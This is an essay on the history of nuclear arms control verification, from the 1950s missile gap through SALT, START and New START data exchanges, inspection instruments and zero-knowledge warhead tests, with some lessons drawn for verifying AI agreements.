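In the late 1950s, American officials could not tell how far ahead or behind the Soviet Union was, because Soviet leaders claimed more long-range missiles than they had and American intelligence could not disprove the claim. Fifty years later, Russia and the United States were exchanging lists of their missiles that included serial numbers.

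### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That December the CIA (1957) estimated that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first became operational, and 500 after two or at most three years. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy warned of a coming "gap" and expected the most dangerous years to be 1960 to 1964.

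The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief. On 5 February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. By June, American analysts had accepted the claim as fact, according to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of histories and documents about the episode. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and Western agencies had no spies with access to the missile programme.

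In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies approved a forecast of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers. The Air Force expected more than the other agencies did in the later years. Analysts later worked out how many there had really been:

| | Actual | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
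| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The Soviet Union had decided to build very few of its first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to deploy widely, and to wait for a better model. American analysts saw missile tests continue and assumed deployment would follow. Self-interest also affected the estimates. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave low ones.

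Some analysts noticed that the evidence did not support a large Soviet missile force. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles could require as many as 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale. By April 1960, a review of about 95 suspected launch locations had confirmed only the test range. The Air Force replied that the other agencies were looking in the wrong places. They could not refute this, because American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

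President Eisenhower's government doubted the missile gap but found it hard to say why in public because, according to the National Park Service, doing so would have exposed American spying. The Park Service also says U-2 photographs had proved the Soviet force was small, but the CIA history says the flights never established how many missiles were deployed. When the official estimate fell in January 1960, suspicious senators asked the CIA's director whether he had changed how he measured the threat.

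Meanwhile the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Khrushchev's bluff made the Soviet Union look strong, but it strengthened the case for an American build-up that left the Soviets further behind. The CIA history concludes that the United States was ahead in missiles by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

### How satellites settled the count

In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the American agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still believed there were about 50.

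The agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. This was enough to dismiss the missile gap long before they could give an exact count, because a large force was much less likely to go entirely unseen than a small one. In a simplified calculation, each launch complex holds eight launchers, as the agencies assumed, and is equally likely to be in the half they had seen or the half they had not. The low forecast of 140 launchers would need about 17 complexes, and the chance that all of them were in the unseen half is less than one in 100,000. For two complexes, the chance is one in four.

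In early 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had already told reporters that the Soviet Union probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes the uproar that followed, which was awkward for Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, later told WGBH that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March that the United States was ahead.

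With Kennedy's approval, Gilpatric announced the American lead in a speech to business leaders on 21 October 1961. Time printed his claim that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. He did not say how many missiles the Soviet Union had or mention the satellites.

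The two countries were then disputing access to West Berlin, and Khrushchev was threatening to act. Gilpatric recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986) that the speech was related to both Berlin and discussions with NATO allies. If Khrushchev was relying on a false impression of strength, the United States could weaken his position by showing that it knew the impression was false.

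### What each side did next

The United States kept building up its forces after it learned that it was ahead. In the same speech, Gilpatric said that it had sped up deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and enlarged its capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. But the more accurate count gave officials a reason to question further growth. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, budget director Kermit Gordon (1963) questioned the need for more than the 950 Minuteman missiles already approved. The Minuteman force eventually stopped growing at 1,000 missiles, alongside 54 older Titans.

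A known lead could also tempt the side ahead to attack. An article in The American Prospect (1994) published notes of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence chiefs briefed Kennedy on a possible nuclear war in late 1963. The article argued that some of the chiefs saw a coming chance for a successful first strike on the Soviet Union. That reading is disputed, because the committee that prepared the study behind the briefing normally examined Soviet attacks on the United States. In any case, Kennedy did not order an attack.

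The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from home, but American agencies estimated that it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, aimed mostly at Europe. Khrushchev first tried to catch up quickly by sending such missiles to Cuba in 1962. The 40 planned launchers would have roughly doubled the number of land-based Soviet launchers able to hit the United States. A later CIA study attributed the decisions to send and to withdraw the missiles to "felt strategic inferiority". Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so Gilpatric's speech was at most one cause.

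The Soviet Union steadily expanded its missile force after the Cuban crisis. In October 1963 the American agencies estimated that it had 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers and forecast 400 to 700 by mid-1969. They saw no sign that it was trying to match American numbers, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). By October 1972 it had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 launchers on submarines, according to a document reproduced by The Black Vault. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* acknowledges that forecasts in the 1960s underestimated the number of launchers by about as much as earlier forecasts had overestimated it.

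Revealing the balance did not end the competition. The United States slowed down after completing a large programme, and the Soviet Union spent a decade catching up. It is hard to say how much the publicity mattered, because Soviet leaders already knew they were behind and could see the United States installing missiles in silos. The leaders who overthrew Khrushchev in 1964 also wanted larger forces of every kind. But Gilpatric's speech ended any benefit the Soviet Union got from exaggerating its forces, so it could look strong only by building real missiles.

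### Three inspections or seven

Soviet leaders were especially wary of foreign inspectors while their force was small. In the talks on a nuclear test ban, they argued that inspections should be voluntary because compulsory ones would let the West spy. According to a 1963 American government paper that Coe and Vaynman cite, their main fear was that inspectors might find targets and improve America's ability to destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike. They also disliked having any authority on their territory that they did not control, according to the paper.

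This fear had some basis, even though inspectors would have been looking only for the sources of tremors. Many Soviet earthquakes occurred around Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, where test missiles also came down. An inspector investigating a tremor there might have learned something about the missile programme.

In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year because he believed, from earlier conversations, that the United States would accept that number. The United States had wanted as many as 20 and came down to seven. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three and the Americans had then asked for more.

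The difference between three and seven visits could have affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose instruments recorded 70 suspicious tremors a year, inspectors chose which to visit at random, and a visit to the site of a secret test always exposed it. The chance of catching a single secret test would be 4 per cent with three visits and 10 per cent with seven. For a series of five tests, the chance of catching at least one would rise from 20 per cent with three visits to 42 per cent with seven. In practice, inspectors could do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, or worse if they could not find the exact place.

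Seven inspections would have revealed little more about Soviet forces than three, so secrecy does not fully explain the deadlock. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Khrushchev had to defend any inspection to his military. Both found it easier to leave out underground tests, and their August 1963 treaty relied on each side's own monitoring.

### From the failed freeze to SALT I

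In January 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the numbers and types of strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. It wanted inspectors to check the missiles and the factories that made them, but the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials did not really want these inspections either, because examining the part of a missile that carries the warhead might have revealed how American warheads were designed to get past defences. At one stage the Soviet Union itself proposed inspections of declared missiles and their factories, presumably because it feared American cheating.

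In May 1972 the two governments signed the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. It barred them from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers, and it limited launchers on submarines. It did not provide for inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the satellites and other "national technical means" that the other used to check compliance, and not to deliberately hide weapons from them.

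Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to better satellites, which let the United States check Soviet compliance without entering the country. The negotiators also limited launchers instead of missiles, because a satellite could reliably photograph a silo but could not count missiles in a warehouse.

Better satellites are only part of the explanation, since Corona had settled the question of the missile gap more than two years before the freeze proposal. The balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union had roughly 200 ICBM launchers, and the United States had several times as many. A freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent, and Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that Moscow objected on these grounds too. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBM launchers built or under construction, against 1,054 American ones, while the United States was ahead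 in bombers and in missiles that could carry several warheads to separate targets. Each side could now accept a halt in launchers without conceding that it was behind.

Soviet officials still would not supply their own numbers. The text of SALT I gave no total for ICBM launchers, so the United States used its own count. During the talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know such details. The American government already had the information, but secrecy also protected the Soviet military's authority at home.

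SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries spent the rest of the 1970s fitting their missiles with more warheads, which satellites could not count.

### The first Soviet numbers

The next treaty, SALT II, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It set lower limits within that total for missiles with several warheads. American negotiators wanted both governments to declare their own starting figures, so that no one could later dispute what the limits applied to. The Soviet Union eventually agreed, and its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, reportedly said that this had repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

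The two governments signed the database with the treaty on 18 June 1979. The database listed the number of weapons in each limited category, including missiles with several warheads. The United States declared 1,054 ICBM launchers, 656 submarine launchers and 573 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers. The figures were public, and the parties were to update them at regular meetings of a joint commission.

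The database left out the weapons' locations, the number of spare missiles each side had in storage and the number of warheads actually in place. The American government learned little from it, since the treaty limited things that satellites could count. It was more useful as a legal baseline, because if the United States later saw an extra launcher, the Soviet Union could not claim that it had been there all along.

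The United States never ratified SALT II, partly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Each side nevertheless agreed to keep to the treaty's terms as long as the other did, but this arrangement broke down in the mid-1980s (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*).

### Locations, serial numbers and test flights

The Soviet Union accepted much more openness under Mikhail Gorbachev, beginning with the 1987 INF Treaty, which provided for inspectors and sensors. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, was signed in July 1991 and took effect in December 1994. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules.

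Each government declared how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had at each base, and the coordinates of its silos. It also declared the dimensions of each missile type and the number of warheads the treaty assigned to that type. It updated this data every six months and reported most changes within days. The two sides could publish many of the figures but kept the coordinates and site plans confidential. Inspectors visited bases to check the declarations, and each side could keep monitors outside a missile factory in the other's country.

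The parties also exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios back during a test flight. Telemetry can show how much weight a missile is able to carry, and therefore whether it might hold more warheads than its owner admits. Dividing an engine's thrust by the acceleration it produces gives the mass it is pushing. If a final stage produces 100,000 newtons of thrust and accelerates at 25 metres per second squared, the mass is 4,000 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 1,500 kilograms, the missile is carrying 2,500 kilograms.

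START I generally banned encryption of the telemetry from missile flight tests and required each side to hand over recordings after a test, with the information needed to interpret them. This revealed far more than a count of missiles would, because the measurements that showed how much a missile could carry also showed how well it worked.

START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 with limits of 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. It required four kinds of disclosure:

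| | How often | What the other government learned |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | Twice a year | Missiles, launchers and bombers by type and base, and the number of deployed warheads |
| Notifications | Usually within days of a change | Movements, conversions, new missiles and eliminations, using each weapon's serial number |
| Inspections | Up to 18 a year | Whether what was at a base matched the declaration |
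| Telemetry | Once a year, for up to five launches | Performance in tests chosen by the side that carried them out |

The public learned much less. Twice a year the United States published three totals for each country, one for each treaty limit, and it usually added a more detailed account of its own forces. The Russian details remained confidential between the two governments.

New START's telemetry rules were a compromise over who would reveal more. Russia was developing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones, so Russian negotiators objected that full exchanges would favour the Americans. New START no longer limited how much weight missiles could carry, so neither side needed telemetry to check compliance. The two countries agreed to exchange data on equal numbers of launches.

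Ten of the 18 inspections could include a check on deployed warheads. The hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to examine. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If a country had put extra warheads on a fifth of its missiles, ten random checks would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 2 per cent of its missiles carried extra warheads, the chance would be about 18 per cent. A small sample could therefore deter large-scale cheating.

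Even with all this, neither side learned how many warheads the other had in storage, how many shorter-range nuclear weapons it had, or where its submarines were patrolling.

### The declared balance

The declarations show how closely the two sides matched at different times. The counting rules changed between treaties, so the figures are best for comparing the countries on a single date:

| Date | Measure | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
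|---|---|---|---|
| June 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| September 1990 | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| September 1990 | Warheads assigned by the treaty | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| February 2011 | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 882 | 521 |
| February 2011 | Deployed warheads | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| September 2022 | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 659 | 540 |
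| September 2022 | Deployed warheads | 1,420 | 1,549 |

The September 2022 exchange was the last. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though his government said it would keep to the limits. He complained that the West wanted access to Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck the Engels bomber base in December 2022, though the United States denied involvement. Putin's argument was close to the Soviet one of 1963, that inspections could help an enemy find and hit targets.

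The United States stopped sending its own detailed data and notifications later in 2023. It voluntarily published its March totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, and invited Russia to do the same, but Russia did not.

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did too. The offer would not have restored the inspections or data exchanges. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Mayhew and colleagues reported that April that nothing had replaced it.

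### What the exchanges added

Each side had already used satellites to count most of the launchers that the other declared. The data exchanges added facts that satellites could not show, such as the number of warheads on a missile. They also made each side's statements easier to test, because a missile found at a base but missing from the declared list of serial numbers was evidence of a violation, whereas without a declaration it might only have meant that analysts had miscounted.

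After the exchanges ended, American analysts could still rule out a large Russian build-up, but they could no longer send inspectors to settle a small discrepancy. In early 2025 the American government said that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit but might have exceeded it by a small number during parts of 2024.

There is less evidence that exchanging numbers calmed the competition. Both sides were still adding warheads when they signed the SALT II database. They made their deepest cuts after 1990, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and neither government wanted to pay for so many weapons. The data made those cuts easier to verify and gave planners less reason to prepare for an imaginary missile gap, but better relations and lower budgets probably did more to cause the cuts.

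Rough parity helped, because a country that is far behind has reason to reject both a freeze and a published comparison. But Gorbachev's willingness to overrule the military, and later the war in Ukraine, seem to explain when Moscow shared or withheld data better than small changes in the balance do. The Soviet Union withheld its figures in 1972, when it had more ICBM launchers than the United States. Russia exchanged detailed data in 2011 even though it had far fewer deployed missiles and bombers, and stopped in 2023, when the two sides were closer.

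The size and safety of the weaker force may matter more than equality between the two sides. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four operational ICBM launchers, all unprotected against a nearby explosion. An attacker who knew where they were could have hoped to destroy them all. By the 1970s it had more than a thousand, many in hardened silos, and hundreds more launchers on submarines. Revealing the number then gave an attacker little help, since enough weapons would survive to retaliate. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the Soviet Union could now safely reveal more about its forces.

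China made a similar argument in 2020 when it declined to join American and Russian arms talks, saying that the two countries, whose arsenals were much larger, should first make deep cuts. Chinese officials have also long defended secrecy about their forces, arguing that it helps a small arsenal survive a first strike.

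## Inspection instruments built to answer one question

X-ray machines and chemical analysers, like the covers over warheads in New START inspections, have let arms inspectors answer one question while most other information stayed hidden. Such tools are the closest treaties have come to selective disclosure.

### Two missiles at a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The factory at Votkinsk that had assembled the SS-20 was still making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The Soviet Union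 might therefore have shipped new SS-20s disguised as SS-25s.

In March 1987 the United States had proposed a comprehensive set of checks with much broader access, including a right to inspect suspicious sites "anywhere, anytime". The Federation of American Scientists recounts that by July the Soviet Union had accepted several of the American proposals in principle, including inspections of missile stocks and facilities. American intelligence agencies and defence contractors then had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors at their own plants, and in August the United States dropped the "anywhere, anytime" demand. The two sides had also just agreed to eliminate these missiles completely, which made checking easier because any SS-20 seen after the deadline would be a violation.

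Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the Votkinsk plant. They could patrol the perimeter and watch the exits day and night for up to 13 years, but could not go in. They measured each railcar large enough to hold a banned missile and could pass it through an X-ray machine called CargoScan. The two-stage SS-20 had a second stage 2.87 metres long, while the three-stage SS-25 had one 3.07 metres long, so an image that showed the lengths of the stages was enough to tell the missiles apart. The inspectors could also choose a missile eight times a year and look inside its opened canister. Soviet inspectors had similar rights outside a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

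The two countries took longer to agree on the machine than on the principle. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to CargoScan's safety procedures and its storage of data on magnetic tape. In March they sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The inspectors had one canister opened, and Lifflander (2015) recalls that it held an intercontinental missile on its way to receive a warhead. The American secretary of state protested, and experts from both countries met at the plant. They changed the operating procedures without reducing what the treaty allowed the machine to show, and scanning began by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

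The missiles leaving Votkinsk had no warheads yet, but those at bases did, so inspectors there could use a neutron detector instead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the detector told the two missile types apart. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed even though their canisters looked the same.

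These instruments could check only for what their designers had foreseen. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, but even if they had continued, a machine built to recognise an SS-20 at one factory would not have found that missile.

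### Enrichment plants and chemical works

A uranium enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while bombs typically use about 90 per cent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) need to know whether a plant is secretly making bomb material. The owner wants to hide the centrifuges, because their design is commercially valuable and could help another country build a bomb.

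By 1983 the main countries with centrifuge technology had worked out a compromise with the agency. The operator must let inspectors into the centrifuge hall within two hours of a request. That is long enough to cover sensitive equipment but too short to rearrange the pipes and remove the evidence of illicit enrichment. Inside, the inspectors follow an agreed route, look for changes in the pipework and measure the gas in the pipes. Some of their instruments show only whether enrichment exceeds a set level. Since the 1990s inspectors have also wiped surfaces for dust, which can contain particles of highly enriched uranium.

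*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that in 1967 West German officials feared the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

The bigger failures happened at places the inspectors never visited. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the IAEA's earlier system, which concentrated on declared plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear weapons program had advanced, governments gave the agency more power to investigate undeclared sites.

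The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, had to deal with a much larger civilian industry. Ordinary factories use some of the chemicals that go into nerve agents, and companies pressed negotiators to protect their trade secrets. If one government suspects another of a violation, it can demand an inspection at short notice. The host may then use "managed access", which includes covering equipment, logging off computers, removing sensitive papers and letting inspectors pick rooms at random rather than see them all. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. No government demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access has been little tested in a real dispute.

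The convention's inspectors can also take samples. Their analyser separates a sample into its components, breaks each component's molecules into fragments and weighs the fragments. The resulting pattern is enough to identify most substances. An unrestricted printout would show a company's competitors what it was making. The inspectors can therefore run the software in a restricted mode that compares each pattern with a library and reports only chemicals on the convention's lists, or closely related ones.

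This protects a company's recipes, but the inspectors can find only what is in the library. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which the lists did not yet include. Software restricted to listed chemicals would have missed it, although the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. Governments added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

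### Measuring a warhead without recording its design

Treaties so far have limited missiles and the warheads mounted on them. An agreement on stored warheads, or on dismantling them, would need a way to confirm that each object is a real warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) points out that a country could otherwise hand over fakes and keep the real ones.

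Measurements that would prove a warhead genuine can also reveal how it works. In the 1989 Black Sea Experiment, the Soviet Union let independent American scientists record gamma rays from one of its warheads. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the resulting publications probably contain the most precise public knowledge of how a real nuclear weapon is built.

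In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston compare two ways of identifying a warhead. Inspectors can check a few agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a minimum mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on this approach between 1996 and 2002. Its weakness is that the host knows exactly what a fake needs to contain. Inspectors can instead compare the object's detailed radiation pattern with that of a template, a warhead they already accept as genuine. This method is harder to fool, but the pattern is highly secret.

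Engineers first tried to protect such measurements with an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement, analyses it automatically and shows only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it may secretly store or transmit the data, while the inspectors worry that it may show green for a fake, particularly since the host usually keeps the equipment between inspections. Nobody has found an easy way to satisfy both sides, because anyone allowed to examine the electronics could also tamper with them.

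In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here, the statement is that an object matches the template.

The host places the object in a sealed container between a neutron source and an array of detectors, each acting as one pixel of an image. Each detector is a tube of gel filled with tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A droplet can turn into a visible bubble when a neutron hits it. The tubes contain no electronics to tamper with. Because the bubbles stay in place, the host can put some in beforehand.

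Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles in one detector, and this number is secret. The two sides openly agree on a total of 1,000, which is what the detector would show with nothing in the way. The host exposes the detector to neutrons out of the inspectors' sight until it holds 700 bubbles, then covers it. The inspection adds 300, and the inspectors count 1,000, a number they already knew. A fake that lets through only enough neutrons for 250 bubbles would produce a count of 950.

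Counts of this kind vary at random, usually by about the square root of the expected count, or about 32 bubbles for a total of 1,000. A genuine warhead would give 950 or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so a count that low in one pixel is only weak evidence of a fake. But if ten pixels each came out about 50 short, the combined shortfall would be 500 against a usual variation of 100, which would almost never happen by chance.

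The preload has to vary at random too. If the host put in exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, by about 17. Inspectors who repeated the measurement could calculate the secret number from the size of that variation. If the preload varies the same way, the total fluctuates as any count of 1,000 would, so neither the total nor its fluctuations reveal the 300.

### Why a random choice deters cheating

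A dishonest host could preload 750 bubbles for the fake, which would bring its total to 1,000. To prevent this, the inspectors measure the template as well. The host has to supply two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes with which object. For the pixel in the example, the possibilities are:

| Preloads | Template (adds 300) | Fake (adds 250) |
|---|---|---|
| 700 in both detectors | 1,000 | 950 |
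| 750 in both detectors | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| 700 and 750, assigned as the host hoped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 700 and 750, assigned the other way round | 1,050 | 950 |

The host escapes detection in a round only if the inspectors choose the assignment it prepared for, which has a probability of one half. The probability that it escapes five rounds in a row is one in 32, or about 3 per cent, so Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 95 per cent.

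The host could also split the difference and preload 725 bubbles in both detectors. The template would then total 1,025 and the fake 975, both within the usual variation. More measurements would expose this trick. Over 40 such pixels, the template's total would be 1,000 bubbles too high, while the usual variation is 200.

Inspectors can test many objects together. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) considers a host that presents nine fakes alongside one genuine template. The host prepares nine sets of detectors for the fakes and one for the template. It will escape detection if the inspectors happen to pair the template with the set made for it, which has a one in ten chance. If the test also misses 10 per cent of mismatches, the host's overall chance of escaping is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent.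 Repeating the test lowers this chance.

Cheating also reveals information the host wants to keep secret. A count of 950 shows the inspectors that the object differs from the template, and a full array could show where. An honest host can leak a little in the same way if its warheads are not quite identical. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest shuffling the detectors before counting, so that inspectors might learn that a small difference exists but not where it is.

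The method proves only that objects match a template, so the template itself must be a real warhead. If it is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Inspectors would take the template from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, on the assumption that such missiles carry real warheads, and would then have to keep it under seal until the test.

### What happened in the laboratory

Glaser, Barak and Goldston first simulated an inspection of an unclassified test object in which a cheat had replaced tungsten rings with lead ones. Using only 60 to 65 detectors, the best statistical test missed fewer than 1 per cent of the fakes at a threshold that wrongly rejected 5 per cent of genuine objects.

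Philippe and colleagues then built a small version at Princeton. Their "warhead" was an arrangement of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a cover, with seven bubble detectors behind it. They compared five arrangements with the reference and calculated how often random variation alone would produce a mismatch at least as large:

| Object inspected | Probability of so large a mismatch by chance |
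|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The identical object passed, and the detectors clearly exposed three of the fakes. The last fake would fail if the two sides had agreed to reject anything below 5 per cent, but pass with a limit of 1 per cent. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for results like this.

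The secrecy was also not quite perfect. The host's measurements of the reference object contained random error whose size depended on the secret counts, so the error could have leaked information over many inspections. Philippe and colleagues say the host can reduce this error as much as it likes by measuring more carefully beforehand. The experiment used no nuclear material and tested only one orientation and one neutron energy, so it showed that the principle works but not that the instrument is ready.

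Other researchers have looked for tests that respond to particular isotopes, since a fake might have the right shape but the wrong plutonium. Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used photons that each isotope's nuclei absorb and re-emit at characteristic energies. They distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from hoaxes with high confidence in realistic measurement times. The photons also pass through a foil whose composition the host keeps secret, so inspectors cannot separate the warhead's effect from the foil's. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) applies a similar idea to neutrons and finds that it would readily expose a fake made with reactor-grade plutonium.

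Some of these systems still record detailed spectra with digital equipment, which brings back the problem of trusting electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a version without them. No treaty yet uses any of these methods.

### What the instruments left in plain view

All these tools protect how something is made or what it contains, but they do little to hide how many a country has. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* records that, under the INF Treaty, the United States declared 689 intermediate-range missiles and the Soviet Union 826, including those not deployed. In a zero-knowledge inspection, the inspectors never learn that a genuine warhead gives 300 bubbles, but they know how many objects passed the test.

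This suited nuclear arms control, because satellites already showed most of the numbers and the most dangerous secrets were in the designs. Declaring 826 missiles also did the Soviet Union little harm, because both sides were about to reduce their totals to zero.

For AI, the number is often what a party would most like to hide, so enrichment monitors that report only whether a level has been exceeded are a better model. If the limit on a training run were 10²⁶ operations, a similar device would give the same answer for runs of 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵, hiding the ninefold difference. Cryptographic proofs about AI computation are meant to do something similar. Such answers could be used to enforce a ceiling, but not to provide the starting figures for a treaty that fixed ratios between the parties, as the Washington naval treaty did.

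### When the technology is everywhere

Vaynman and Volpe ask why inspection is safer for some technologies than others, and emphasise two features. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If they use it almost everywhere, inspectors checking one item will see many other things unrelated to the agreement.

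They examined 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

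Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand category a "dead zone". Their main example is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle in the ban, and the United States struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian uses of space. Poor relations do not fully explain the failure, since the two governments signed SALT II on missiles in June 1979 while the satellite talks were stalled.

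Their theory also helps explain why a missile freeze failed in 1964 and SALT I succeeded in 1972. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for satellites and weapons. By the early 1970s its weapons were in silos and its space rockets had become visibly different, so American analysts could tell the two apart without inspectors. Satellite cameras had also improved, and it is hard to say which change mattered more.

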